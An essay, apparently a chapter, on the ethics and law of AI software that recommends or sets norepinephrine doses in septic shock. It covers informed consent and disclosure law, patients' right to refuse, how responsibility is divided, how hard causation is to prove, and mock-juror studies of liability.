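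A second opinion is more useful if the second doctor writes down a dose before seeing the software's. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends this independent assessment and practice on simulated cases that contain deliberate errors. This kind of second opinion takes time, but the hospital can reserve it for the few decisions where the disagreement is large.

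If a trial shows that the software's unusual doses help patients, the hospital can ask reviewers only whether they know of a specific reason the dose would be dangerous for this patient, such as a wrong reading, fingers turning blue or a decision to move to comfort care, rather than whether they would have chosen the dose themselves. The woman's doctor would still have such a reason, given the Japanese trial's results in older patients with high pressure targets.

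## Telling patients and asking for their consent

A doctor who has checked a recommendation and decided to follow it must still decide what to tell the patient. In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Cohen (2020) imagines a man with prostate cancer whose doctor recommends surgery instead of monitoring the tumour. She explains the operation, its benefits, and the risks of incontinence and erectile dysfunction, but doesn't mention that she relied on software that had analysed his age, the size of his tumour and the rest of his record. Cohen asks whether the man has given informed consent, legally or ethically. He could start with monitoring and choose surgery later, but he can't undo surgery, so he needs to hear anything that might change his mind before he agrees to it.

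### What informed consent needs

*Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes informed consent as a patient's permission for a medical act, given without undue interference and based on full, understandable information. The patient must have the capacity to understand and weigh the decision. She must also have the material information, meaning whatever would matter to a reasonable person in her position, and know the alternatives, including no treatment.

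A patient who starts a blood-pressure tablet learns much about the treatment after agreeing to it. But a doctor treating septic shock can report only how groups of patients fared on each of two doses, not what either dose would do for this patient.

Average outcomes are enough for valid consent, and surgeons rely on them for every irreversible operation. But for a learned dosing system's recommendation, even an average may not exist. No trial has compared 0.10 with 0.30 µg/kg/min in patients like the woman with the perforated bowel, so her doctor has only the software's estimate from old records.

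The right to withdraw consent also loses most of its use. The woman's family can tell the doctors to stop, but nothing they see at the bedside would show them that the dose was wrong.

### Agreeing to the drug, the adviser and the machine

A patient who consents to norepinephrine hasn't necessarily agreed to let software help choose the dose, or to let it change the dose by itself.

| What the patient agrees to | What she needs to know | What happens if she refuses |
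|---|---|---|
| Norepinephrine | Its purpose, its risks and the alternatives | She may die of shock |
| Software helping to choose the dose | How far its doses may depart from usual care, and on what evidence | Doctors choose the dose as they did before |
| Software changing the dose by itself | Who is watching, how quickly they can step in, and what happens if it fails | Someone approves or sets each dose |

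English law separates the nature of a treatment from its risks. Since *Chatterton v Gerson* (1981), a patient who agrees to treatment after being told in broad terms what it involves has given real consent, so the doctors do not commit battery. They may still be negligent if they fail to explain the risks. On that test, the woman's agreement to norepinephrine would be real even if nobody mentioned the software. It is less clear that her agreement would cover a machine setting the dose alone, because patients may assume that a qualified person is treating them. For example, a patient's consent to surgery does not allow the surgeon to let a skilful vet operate, even if the operation goes perfectly.

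Software that only advises doctors can come close to making treatment decisions alone. Cohen compares undisclosed software to an undisclosed substitute doctor, and thinks the comparison is stronger the more automatically doctors adopt the software's advice. A hospital can measure how automatically they do so by counting how often they accept recommendations that differ from the dose they had planned. If they accept 98% of them, it would be misleading to describe the software to patients as "one of the things your doctor considers".

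### Hatherley's case against a duty to disclose

Many ethicists hold that clinicians must tell patients when they use such software. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, argues that a clinician who says nothing does no wrong, because the four main arguments for a duty to tell patients all fail. He leaves open whether telling them would be wise.

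According to the risk argument, patients must have the chance to accept or refuse substantial risks, and learned systems bring several. Attackers can feed them manipulated data, the systems often perform worse in a new hospital, and they may work less well for some ethnic groups. Hatherley replies that the most likely motive for manipulating data is insurance fraud, which threatens insurers more than patients. If software performs badly in a new hospital, Hatherley argues, staff should fix it, restrict it or stop using it rather than warn patients. Doctors also have biases, and nobody expects them to disclose these before treating someone.

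His reply about performance is convincing where a hospital can remove the risk beforehand. In septic shock some risk always remains, because even a large trial would show only that the software's doses help on average. But the doctors' doses carry the same kind of risk. The guideline panel rated the evidence for the fluid volume it suggests as low certainty, so a hospital that told patients only about the software's uncertainty would mislead them about the alternative.

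The rights argument relies on Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, who defend a right to refuse AI in diagnosis and treatment planning, which patients can exercise only if they know that AI is being used. Ploug and Holm derive this right from a broader right to act on rational concerns about the future, for example that AI will outmatch doctors or that a few companies will monopolise it. Hatherley answers that this broader right would cover far too much. People have equally rational concerns about managed care, in which insurers control treatment to limit costs, but patients have no right to opt out of it. He adds that once manufacturers build machine learning into X-ray and ECG machines, hospitals would have to keep a second set of equipment for people who refuse.

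A vasopressor adviser doesn't raise that practical problem, because doctors can still dose as they did before. The woman may also refuse for a more personal reason than concern about society, such as not wanting a dose that nobody has tested in patients like her. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues, 2026), which discusses language models that advise doctors, gives most weight to refusals that protect privacy, human oversight or fair treatment, and less to a general claim to control which thinking aids a doctor uses.

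According to the materiality argument, doctors must disclose whatever would matter to the patient's decision. Jessica Findley and colleagues propose that information is probably material if it would lead many patients to decide differently. Hatherley replies, following Cohen, that doctors draw on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and their last 30 patients without listing them. He also denies that patients' reactions can determine what doctors owe them. In a homophobic society many patients might refuse a gay doctor, but doctors would still have no duty to disclose their sexuality. People often distrust algorithms, but Hatherley knew of no evidence that they distrust doctors who use algorithms. He considers the distrust irrational anyway, and concludes that a "reasonable patient" would not share it.

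The comparison with lectures works when the software confirms what the doctor already had in mind, but works badly when it triples the dose. The size of the departure from usual care and the evidence for it then matter to the patient, and both would matter just as much if the idea had come from a journal. So the duty seems to arise from the unusual dose, though an honest doctor would still mention the software when explaining where the dose came from.

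The autonomy argument for telling patients is that software can distort a shared decision, because its makers built values into it or because the doctor can't explain its advice. Hatherley's examples include DreaMed Advisor Pro, which recommends insulin doses that keep blood sugar under control, although some patients would rather avoid the dangerous lows this can cause. He replies that textbooks contain values too, and that software that only advises leaves doctor and patient free to discuss what they want, as long as the doctor knows which values it contains. He adds that if the doctor can't explain the advice, telling the patient it came from a machine doesn't help explain it.

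Hatherley's proviso is hard for a busy doctor to meet. A doctor who sees "0.30" on a screen probably doesn't know that the reward counted only survival. The hospital has to tell her this before she can have the conversation he relies on.

Hatherley also thinks a duty to disclose could do harm, because hospitals and developers could defend the use of unfit software by saying they had told the patient about it.

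### Whether his case covers software that acts alone

Hatherley limits his argument to locked systems, which do not change after approval, and to decision support. He excludes systems that help deliver treatment, such as robotic surgery.

Much of Hatherley's case depends on having a clinician between the software and the patient. Software can change a pump's dose directly, which a clinician's half-remembered lecture cannot. If it does so without approval, nobody discusses the new dose with the patient or with colleagues before the patient receives it. Hatherley's objections concern the strong version of Ploug and Holm's right to refuse, which covers any use of software. The weaker version covers only diagnosis and planning done entirely by software, but a patient would need to know about a closed-loop system to exercise even that right.

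His point about unfit software does apply here. If a closed-loop system isn't safe, the hospital should not connect it, whatever the patient has signed.

Whether a machine acts alone cannot be the only test of when to ask for special consent, because some machines already act alone without it. Some ventilators adjust their own settings within limits, and some devices adjust anaesthetic gas in the same way, but a doctor chooses the goal. A controller that keeps blood pressure at a target the doctor has chosen is similar, and a sentence about it in the ordinary explanation of intensive care would be enough. Software that chose the dose from its own estimate of survival and gave it without approval would replace the judgement that patients expect from a doctor, so a hospital should not use it that way without explicit agreement.

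Someone with a closed-loop insulin pump gives fuller consent. She wears the device and can switch it off, and she enters her meals and sees her glucose readings.

### What consent cannot do

In *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) support Hatherley's worry about cover. Consent can make acceptable what would otherwise be wrong, but they argue that it cannot make up for poor evidence. Patients cannot judge whether a hospital's software works, just as they cannot inspect its sterilising practices. The hospital owes safe and fair care to everyone, including patients who sign any form they are given.

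Their example is an automated warning that a patient is at high risk of sepsis. Typically neither the patient nor her doctor can opt out of it. Mentioning it on an admission form therefore gives her no choice and doesn't lower the standard of accuracy the hospital must meet. They criticise such forms as "front-door consent". Patients rarely read them but must accept them to get any care at the clinic.

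Cohen thinks the legal case for disclosure is strongest when the doctor has no good reason to believe the software's recommendation. Spector-Bagdady and London agree that a reasonable patient would want to know this, but they object that the patient's consent wouldn't make it right to use a tool the doctor has reason to think faulty. Cohen himself wonders why a society that wants hospitals to use tested software would not simply require testing.

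Trials of unproven treatments rely on more than participants' consent. A committee has also judged the risk, and the results can show whether the treatment works. A hospital that wants to follow recommendations like 0.30 before anyone has tested them needs a trial, and improving the consent form cannot replace one.

For tools that are good enough to use, Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, propose a way to decide what patients should hear. The Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* reports their warning that disclosing every tool is impractical and could overwhelm patients and erode trust. Mello, in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, sets out the two factors they use:

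- Physical risk, which depends on the danger the tool poses, the likelihood that an error will reach the patient, and how serious the harm would be.
- The patient's ability to act on the information, by opting out or by changing her behaviour in a way that helps her.

Depending on the answers, the hospital asks for permission, tells the patient, or does neither. Software that reads an ECG for a cardiologist to check would probably need neither. An insulin pump poses a real physical risk and its wearer can do a great deal about it, so the hospital should ask for permission.

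In septic shock, the two factors conflict. The physical risk is very high, but an unconscious patient cannot act on the information. There may still be reason to disclose it, because her daughter may be able to act on it now, and the patient may be able to when she wakes. Hospital policy also matters, since a hospital that offers no way to decline the software has itself removed the patient's ability to act.

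### The law on disclosure

About half of American states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would, and the rest require them to disclose what a reasonable patient would consider significant. Some states require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures. Cohen concluded in 2020 that, under either standard, a doctor who used software to help form a recommendation would usually not be liable for not telling the patient about it.

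Cohen thought liability was more likely if the patient asked about software and the doctor misled her, if nobody could explain how the software worked, if it had an outsized role in the decision, or if the hospital had adopted it to save money. In court, he would draw on cases like *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), in which New Jersey's supreme court held that a patient could sue because he had asked for a particular surgeon and other members of the group operated instead. Cohen was unsure that a court would extend this reasoning to software.

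A patient would also have to prove that the undisclosed risk came about, and that she or a prudent person in her place would have refused the treatment. The first is very hard to prove in septic shock because nobody can see what would have happened under a different treatment. In the Japanese trial, 101 patients in the high-target group died, about 28 more than expected. If the high target saved nobody, there was roughly a 28% chance that it caused any given death in that group, while civil courts usually require a probability above 50%.

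The courts have added little since 2020. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), the law professor Sara Gerke says that case law remains limited and that in most cases consent law still does not require disclosing the use of AI.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* requires practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes to tell their patients. According to the American Medical Association's *Issue brief state legislative update AI health care*, those purposes include recommending a course of treatment, so the law appears to cover a system that recommends vasopressor treatment. Civil penalties run from $5,000 to $250,000 per violation, according to the Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*.

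A second Texas law, House Bill 149, requires disclosure by the date of treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The Texas Medical Association describes the law as applying when a patient "interacts with" an AI system, which a patient in septic shock never does, but the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) reads it as covering any use of AI in diagnosis or treatment. A Texas hospital would be wise to assume it must tell patients or their representatives.

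In the United Kingdom, *Montgomery v Lanarkshire* (2015) requires doctors to disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would attach significance to it, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. They must also explain reasonable alternatives. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley* (2023), the Supreme Court held that professional judgement determines which alternatives are reasonable. A doctor who rejects a dose of 0.30 as too dangerous therefore doesn't have to mention it. That could change if a trial showed that the software's unusual doses save lives, because few doctors could then call them unreasonable.

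British data-protection law adds a rule for significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. If such a decision uses health data, the organisation needs the person's explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest. It must also tell the person about the decision and let them ask for a human to intervene. Parliament relaxed the rule for many automated decisions in 2025 but kept it for health data. An unconscious patient can't give explicit consent, so a hospital would need the public-interest basis to let software set her norepinephrine dose on its own. Without that basis, a clinician would have to be meaningfully involved, and confirming every dose without checking it probably wouldn't count.

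The EU's data-protection law contains a similar rule. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has also required disclosure to people who interact directly with an AI system, as Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*. This requirement covers a hospital chatbot but not dosing software that only staff see.

Italy goes further by giving people a right to know about the use of AI technologies in healthcare, under Article 7 of Law 132/2025, published as Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025). Il Sole 24 Ore's *Hi-Tech Healthcare* reads the law as requiring specific consent, in writing or digital form, but the text of Article 7 supports only a right to information. The article also leaves the treatment decision to doctors in every case. An Italian hospital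 could probably let a controller maintain a blood pressure that a doctor had chosen, but it would struggle to justify software that chose the survival dose and gave it without approval.

### What patients say they want

In American surveys cited by Mello, Char and Xu, 60% of adults said they would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI, and only a third trusted health systems to use it responsibly. 63% said it was "very true" that they would want to know about AI in their care. Because the questions were general, the answers don't show how many people would refuse a particular treatment after hearing about the software, which is what Findley's test requires.

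For *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* (2026), Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues surveyed 21 members of patient and family advisory councils in one American hospital network and interviewed 20 of them. Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| All patients should be told how AI is used in their care | 4.48 |
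| Patients should be able to opt out | 3.33 |
| AI should have sole responsibility for treatment decisions | 1.38 |

Most participants wanted patients to know, but their average rating for a right to opt out was a lukewarm 3.33, which could mean that nearly everyone was neutral or that the group was sharply divided. All but one of the 21 participants were white and 17 had degrees, so the figures are weak evidence about other patients. The interviews are more useful for planning. In them, participants said they wanted to hear about AI from their clinician, in plain language and well before any stressful or urgent moment.

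Stein and colleagues also conclude that a doctor who overrules the software doesn't need to tell the patient, because patients expect doctors to make that judgement. That seems right for a system that nobody has shown to be better than usual care. If a trial had shown a benefit, a patient might reasonably want to know why her doctor was withholding it.

Other studies found more disagreement. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient compared his doctor to a plumber, whose tools he would never ask about, while another wanted to know when AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulizio, Dua and colleagues, 2026) reports focus groups with 19 people from a large Texas medical centre, in which the clinicians and patient advocates disagreed about notifying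 patients. A short explanation, with more detail for anyone who asks, would suit both patients who want to know about the use of AI and those who don't.

### A patient in shock

Doctors can legally treat a patient without consent when she can't give it and the treatment can't wait. That covers starting norepinephrine in someone whose blood pressure is collapsing, and reasonably covers using software to help choose a first dose within the usual range.

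The emergency exception applies to decisions that can't wait, and it doesn't obviously cover tripling the woman's dose. Her blood pressure is on target at a dose of 0.10, so even if the software is right, her doctors have time to telephone her daughter before they follow its advice. Many other decisions about unconscious patients in intensive care can also wait.

The daughter's legal power to decide depends on where they live. In many American states, a close relative can consent or refuse on the patient's behalf. In England, a relative can do so only if the patient or a court has granted that power. Otherwise the doctors decide in the patient's best interests and must consult her family where practicable. In either case, it is much more useful to ask the daughter whether her mother would have objected to doctors using such software, or to a dose far from the usual one, than to ask for her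 own opinion of computers.

Clinicians cannot discuss the system with patients or families before every dose. If each of the 18 decisions over three days had an independent 10% chance of producing a recommendation far outside usual care, about 85% of patients would face at least one. The hospital should therefore explain the system once, early in the stay, and speak to the family again only before following such a recommendation. Patients awaiting major surgery can hear about the system at their pre-operative appointment, when they are calm enough to ask questions.

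If there was no time to ask a patient for consent, the doctors should tell her about the software when she is well enough, and give her a written explanation because people often remember little of intensive care. She can then ask questions, object to the software being used in any later admission, and complain if she thinks someone treated her badly. The doctors should also tell her whether they followed an unusual recommendation, and explain that nobody can know whether it helped.

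Families of patients who died should get the same explanation. Some will conclude that the software killed their relative, and the doctors can't prove them wrong. The conversation will be painful, but it would be worse for a family to find the recommendation in the records a year later.

### Whether refusal is possible

Temsah and colleagues distinguish a patient who does not want a tool used in her care from one who wants the hospital to provide a separate service without it. They see no general duty to maintain that service. For software that advises on vasopressors, the two requests are nearly the same, because the alternative is the care the unit gave before it bought the software.

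The hospital should record a refusal before the recommendation appears. In Nagendran and colleagues' experiment, doctors who saw the AI's suggestion chose different doses from those who got no advice, so a doctor who has seen a suggestion may still be influenced by it after the patient refuses. Staff should therefore be able to switch the display off for one patient. They should also tell the family which tools will stay on, because a hospital-wide sepsis alert may be impossible to turn off for one person.

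Over time, doctors may lose practice at dosing without the software, and a patient who declines it would then get worse care than she would have had before the hospital installed it. Santangelo and colleagues say that when a clinically reasonable alternative exists, hospitals should respect a refusal without delaying the patient's care or making it worse. A hospital can meet that standard only if its doctors regularly set doses unaided.

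If a trial had shown that the software saved three more lives in every hundred, refusing it would raise a patient's risk of death by about three percentage points. A competent patient may still refuse, as she may refuse any treatment. A relative should refuse only if the patient would have wanted to, and the doctors should state the likely increase in risk plainly.

### A model disclosure

Mello lists six things to disclose: that the hospital uses an AI tool, what the tool does, how it works and the clinician's role, why the hospital believes it improves care, how the hospital monitors it, and what choices the patient has. For dosing in septic shock, the doctor should also explain what would happen without the software and what nobody can know. A doctor could say the following to the daughter in under two minutes. The example assumes a trial has taken place, and its figures are invented.

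> Your mother is on norepinephrine, a drug that keeps her blood pressure up. Every four hours a computer program suggests a dose, based on what happened to earlier patients. A doctor reviews each suggestion and decides the dose. The program can't change the pump. In a trial of about 7,100 patients, 73 in every 100 lived when doctors could see the program's suggestions, and 70 in every 100 when they couldn't. We can't tell whether it will help your mother, and we won't know afterwards either. Without it, we would choose the dose ourselves from her blood pressure and the usual guidelines. Either way, too much can disturb her heartbeat and too little can damage her organs. If we want to follow a suggestion that is far from the usual dose, we'll speak to you first unless there is no time. Any doctor or nurse looking after her can stop us using the program, and so can she if she wakes up. If you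 think she wouldn't want it, we'd like to know. She will have the same team either way. The hospital checks the results every month, including for patients of her age.

If the software could change the dose on its own, the doctor would have to replace the end of the first paragraph with an explanation of the limits on each change, who is watching, and how quickly that person can take over.

If no trial had taken place, the second paragraph would have to read something like "The makers estimate from old records that three more people in every hundred would live. Nobody has tested this on patients." A committee should draft the disclosure before it buys the system. If it can't honestly say more than that, it should not ask a frightened relative to accept the software's unusual doses outside a trial.

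## Deciding who answers for harm

Suppose the woman's doctors followed the software and raised her norepinephrine to 0.30 µg/kg/min, and she died two days later. Her daughter might ask who was to blame, who should pay, and what happened. Habli and colleagues point out that moral responsibility and legal liability can each exist without the other. A doctor who confirms a dangerous dose without looking at it deserves blame even if the patient is unharmed and has nothing to sue for. A hospital may have to pay for a nurse's mistake even if its managers did everything right. Whether or not anyone was at fault, the hospital owes the daughter an account of what happened and a serious attempt to stop it happening again.

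### The conditions for responsibility

Habli and colleagues use two conditions for responsibility that go back to Aristotle. Under the control condition, a person is responsible for a decision only if she controlled it or lost control of it through recklessness. Under the knowledge condition, she must also have understood the decision and its likely consequences well enough, or have been negligent in not understanding them. The table applies both conditions to the dose of 0.30.

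| | Control | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Can refuse the dose, but cannot change how the software chose it | Knows the patient, but not why the software prefers 0.30 |
| Hospital | Bought the software, set its authority and can switch it off | Could have asked for the evidence, but may lack the staff to judge it |
| Developer | Chose the records, the reward and the dose bands, but is absent when the patient gets the drug | Knows how the software works, but not this patient or the reasons missing from the records |
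| Regulator | Can refuse or withdraw approval, but has no say over a single dose | Sees mainly what the developer submits |

Habli and colleagues conclude that no one involved robustly meets both conditions for being responsible for the software's decisions. They accept that the doctor meets both for her own final choice to follow the software's advice. But a heavy workload and long reliance on the software can make that choice less free than it looks.

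The exceptions for recklessness and negligence narrow the problem a good deal. A committee that never asked how many patients in the woman's state had received band 4 is at fault for its ignorance, and so is a developer who never checked whether patients on low doses were moving to comfort care. People could have found out much of what they did not know about a harmful system. The difficult cases are those in which everyone built, tested and used the system carefully and a patient still died because of its advice.

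### The responsibility gap and the replies to it

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, summarise his claim that as systems become more automatic, they reach a point where nobody has enough control over them to be responsible for what they do. The claim is stronger for a closed-loop system than for an advisory system whose every dose needs a doctor's approval.

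Daniel Tigard, one of the philosophers who deny that there is a gap, points out that people already assign responsibility in complicated cases. Pet owners answer for the damage their animals do, even when they had no direct control over them. A society can therefore decide who pays, but the owner of a gentle dog that bites for the first time may have done nothing wrong. The comparison therefore helps more with the daughter's question about money than with her question about blame.

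Bleher and Braun think the usual problem is that too many people could be held responsible, which they call diffusion of responsibility. In a German hospital, the head physician is legally responsible for the department and the management for staff and equipment, while the patient may sue the attending physician personally. Software adds its developers and suppliers to the list. When many people could act, each may assume that someone else will, as bystanders at an accident often do. On this view, a responsibility gap appears when an institution manages diffusion badly, and the remedy is to agree beforehand who does what. That is good advice for a hospital, but it helps less when a patient dies even though everyone did their part.

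Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, argue that developers owe patients a duty of care because they choose to take part in treatment when they build software to influence it. A developer that breaches this duty shares responsibility for harm it could reasonably have foreseen. It also usually acts more freely than the doctor, who may find it hard to refuse a system that a national body has endorsed, her hospital has bought, her insurer expects her to use and her patient has asked for.

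Smith and colleagues call harmful recommendations "foreseeably unforeseeable", because the company that develops a system knows that some will occur and that some doctors will unwittingly follow them. This is their answer to a developer who might say that nobody could have foreseen a particular recommendation. Their example is a research model, never used on patients, that learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia because hospitals had sent asthmatic patients to intensive care and saved them. A busy doctor who trusted the model might have sent an asthmatic patient with pneumonia home. Smith and colleagues add that a "user beware" warning does not pass all the responsibility to the doctor, since the company also knows that doctors check recommendations imperfectly.

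Part of their argument assumes software that keeps learning and may change its advice. Developers of a locked system have even less excuse. The AI Clinician's policy gives one recommendation for each of 750 patient states, so its developers could have a panel of doctors read every recommendation before the system is used on any patient.

But foreseeing harm is not enough to make someone blameworthy. A surgeon knows that some of her patients will die, but nobody blames her for those deaths if she operates well. Smith and colleagues accept that a company may protect itself by taking real steps against the risks it foresees. They want developers, clinicians and hospitals to agree on criteria before they use a system, and to divide responsibility after each incident. Suppose someone enters a 70 kg patient's weight as 170 kg, so that the pump delivers nearly two and a half times the intended dose.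 The hospital answers for the entry, the developer for software that accepted a sudden change of 100 kg, and the doctor for missing the wrong weight on her screen.

Another proposal is for someone to accept responsibility in advance. In 2015, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested that a high-ranking person could agree to answer for whatever a military robot does. In a hospital, that person could be the medical director. The objection is that such an agreement can transfer the duty to explain and to pay compensation, but not guilt, so blaming the director for a death she could not have prevented would make her a scapegoat.

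The proposal is more convincing if the person who signs also has power over the system. A medical director who sees the system's results and can restrict it or switch it off has the control and knowledge that were missing before. If she ignores a run of bad results, the fault is hers. If nobody could have done better, nobody deserves blame, as with a rare reaction to a well-tested drug. Even then, the daughter is owed an explanation and perhaps money.

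### Why the harm may be impossible to prove

Anyone who seeks compensation for a patient's death has to connect it to the system. Suppose hospitals run a trial so large that chance plays no part in the results. Of every 100 patients treated under the system, 18 die, compared with 20 of every 100 under usual care. The system is better on average, but a relative of one of the 18 wants to know whether that patient would have lived under usual care.

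Sort every 100 patients by what would happen to them under each kind of care:

| | Would live under usual care | Would die under usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Would live under the system | Safe either way | Saved by the system: $s$ |
| Would die under the system | Killed by the system: $k$ | Would die either way: $b$ |

The deaths under the system are the bottom row, and the deaths under usual care are the right-hand column:

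$$k + b = 18, \qquad s + b = 20.$$

Nobody can observe $b$, because each patient gets only one kind of care. If $b$ is 18, the system caused no deaths and prevented two. If $b$ is 0, it caused 18 deaths and prevented 20 others. Both possibilities produce the same trial results, so the system could have caused none, some or all of the 18 deaths.

Now suppose the system is worse than usual care, with 22 deaths against 20:

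$$k + b = 22, \qquad s + b = 20.$$

Since $s$ cannot be negative, $b$ is at most 20. So $k$ is at least 2, and the system caused at least 2 of the 22 deaths, or 9%. It may have caused all of them, because $b$ could be 0. The 9% minimum is far below the 50% that a civil claim usually has to exceed.

In general, if the death rates are $p_{\text{system}}$ and $p_{\text{usual}}$, the guaranteed share is

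$$1 - \frac{p_{\text{usual}}}{p_{\text{system}}},$$

or zero if the system has the lower death rate. It passes one half only when the system more than doubles the death rate, which here means more than 40 deaths in every 100 patients. An investigator who saw anything like that would have stopped the trial long before. The 28% for the Japanese trial's high pressure target, which assumed that the high target saved nobody, is a lower limit of the same kind. Without that assumption, the true share could be anywhere from there to 100%.

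Other evidence can narrow the range. If the trial showed 45 deaths against 20 among older patients whose blood pressure was already on target, the guaranteed share for such patients would be 56%. The patient's chart may also help. If it shows a fatal heart rhythm starting minutes after a huge increase in dose, an expert can reasonably blame the increase.

Lawsuits can catch gross errors but will mostly miss a treatment policy that is slightly too aggressive for everyone, even if it does more damage in total. If such a policy caused two extra deaths per hundred patients, it would kill 200 out of 10,000, and perhaps none of the families could prove their case.

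Some American states let patients claim damages for a lost chance of survival. Under a common formula, a patient whose chance fell from 80% to 78% would receive 2% of full damages, or $10,000 on a claim worth $500,000, which might not cover the experts' fees. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords refused by three votes to two to allow such claims for medical negligence in England.

### How liability settles on the doctor

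*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) compares the doctor to a heat sink, which draws unwanted heat out of a machine, because she absorbs the liability for a recommendation she had no part in producing. Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a group of Bradford hospitals, listed his own potential exposure to this liability among the paper's competing interests.

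The argument for suing over the doctor's conduct rather than suing the developer rests on what is easiest to prove in an English court. The family must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care. If she did, her employer has to pay under vicarious liability, which gives the family a defendant with money. To win against the developer under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the family must find and prove a defect in opaque software, which takes expensive experts. The Act appears not to cover software supplied without hardware, and courts applying it judge a product as it was when it was supplied, so later updates don't count.

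The doctor can ask the developer to contribute to the damages, but she must prove that the developer is also liable, and the contract may have ruled out such claims. Lawton and colleagues see a precedent in Tesla crashes. In many of these crashes, Autopilot handed back control less than a second before impact, and they think an English court would probably still hold the driver liable.

The learned intermediary doctrine in American law may have a similar effect. It generally lets a drug company meet its duty to warn by warning the prescribing doctor instead of the patient. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, argue that the doctrine works differently when software advises a clinician than when a chatbot advises patients directly. The developer of a vasopressor adviser could try to claim the doctor as its intermediary, which would be harder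 for a chatbot company with no doctor in between.

Smith and colleagues argue that it matters whom the family sues, although the hospital's insurer usually pays, because a lawsuit harms a doctor professionally and personally even if she pays nothing. They add that a company that never pays has little reason to make its software safer than it must be to sell. Lawton and colleagues also worry about how doctors recover from serious errors. Some suffer depression or post-traumatic stress, and learning from the mistake often helps. If nobody can explain why the software was wrong, the doctor may learn only to stop using it.

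The argument is weaker for errors that a doctor can be expected to catch than for moderate errors, which look like ordinary differences of opinion. Doctors in the Imperial College simulation caught most of the extreme doses, so a doctor who lets through a tenfold overdose has missed the kind of error that doctors usually catch. Lawton and colleagues think it would be fairer for a doctor to accept liability if the software only showed the likely results of each option and left the decision to her.

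### What mock jurors think of doctors who disagree with software

Courts have decided few negligence cases about medical AI, so researchers have asked potential jurors to judge hypothetical ones. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited about 2,000 American adults in March 2020. Each read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor had consulted an approved AI system about a chemotherapy dose. The system advised either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. The analysis excluded participants who had misunderstood the case, leaving 1,356.

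In 2023 and 2024, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). German courts rely heavily on court-appointed experts, so doctors' opinions matter more there than the public's. Higher ratings in the table suggest a lower risk of liability.

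| Software advised | Doctor gave | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose | Unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose | Standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose | Unusual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

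The lowest ratings in every group went to doctors who gave an unusual dose when the software had recommended the standard one. The two middle rows correspond to the choice between 0.30 and 0.10 for the woman with the perforated bowel. In 2020, doctors who followed unusual advice were rated slightly better than those who kept to the standard dose, although legal scholars had predicted that jurors would punish any doctor who gave an unusual dose on a computer's advice. In the later samples, chance could explain the difference. These results give her doctors no clear legal reason to prefer either dose, so they can decide on medical grounds.

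The penalty for overruling standard advice also shrank among Americans, from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. One oncology case cannot show whether attitudes to AI caused the change, but hospitals should be careful about basing policy on the 2020 figure.

Both experiments leave out the hardest part of a septic shock case, which is that jurors would not know whether the treatment had caused the harm or whether the software had been right. Tacconelli and colleagues told participants that the treatment had undoubtedly caused the harm. Tobia and colleagues note that doctors who rejected the advice in their scenarios had rejected correct advice, so participants may have punished them more for ignoring the right answer than for disagreeing with a machine. The scenarios also described an approved system in routine use, and jurors might think less of a doctor who followed software that nobody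 had tried on patients.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people considered lawsuits against radiologists. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain. When the scenario didn't mention AI, 56% of participants sided with the patient. That share fell to 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and rose to nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

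Information about the software's mistakes made participants more lenient. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, support for the patient fell from a half to a third if participants were told how often the AI wrongly gave an all-clear. A hospital can't give jurors such a figure for vasopressor doses, because nobody knows which past recommendations were wrong.

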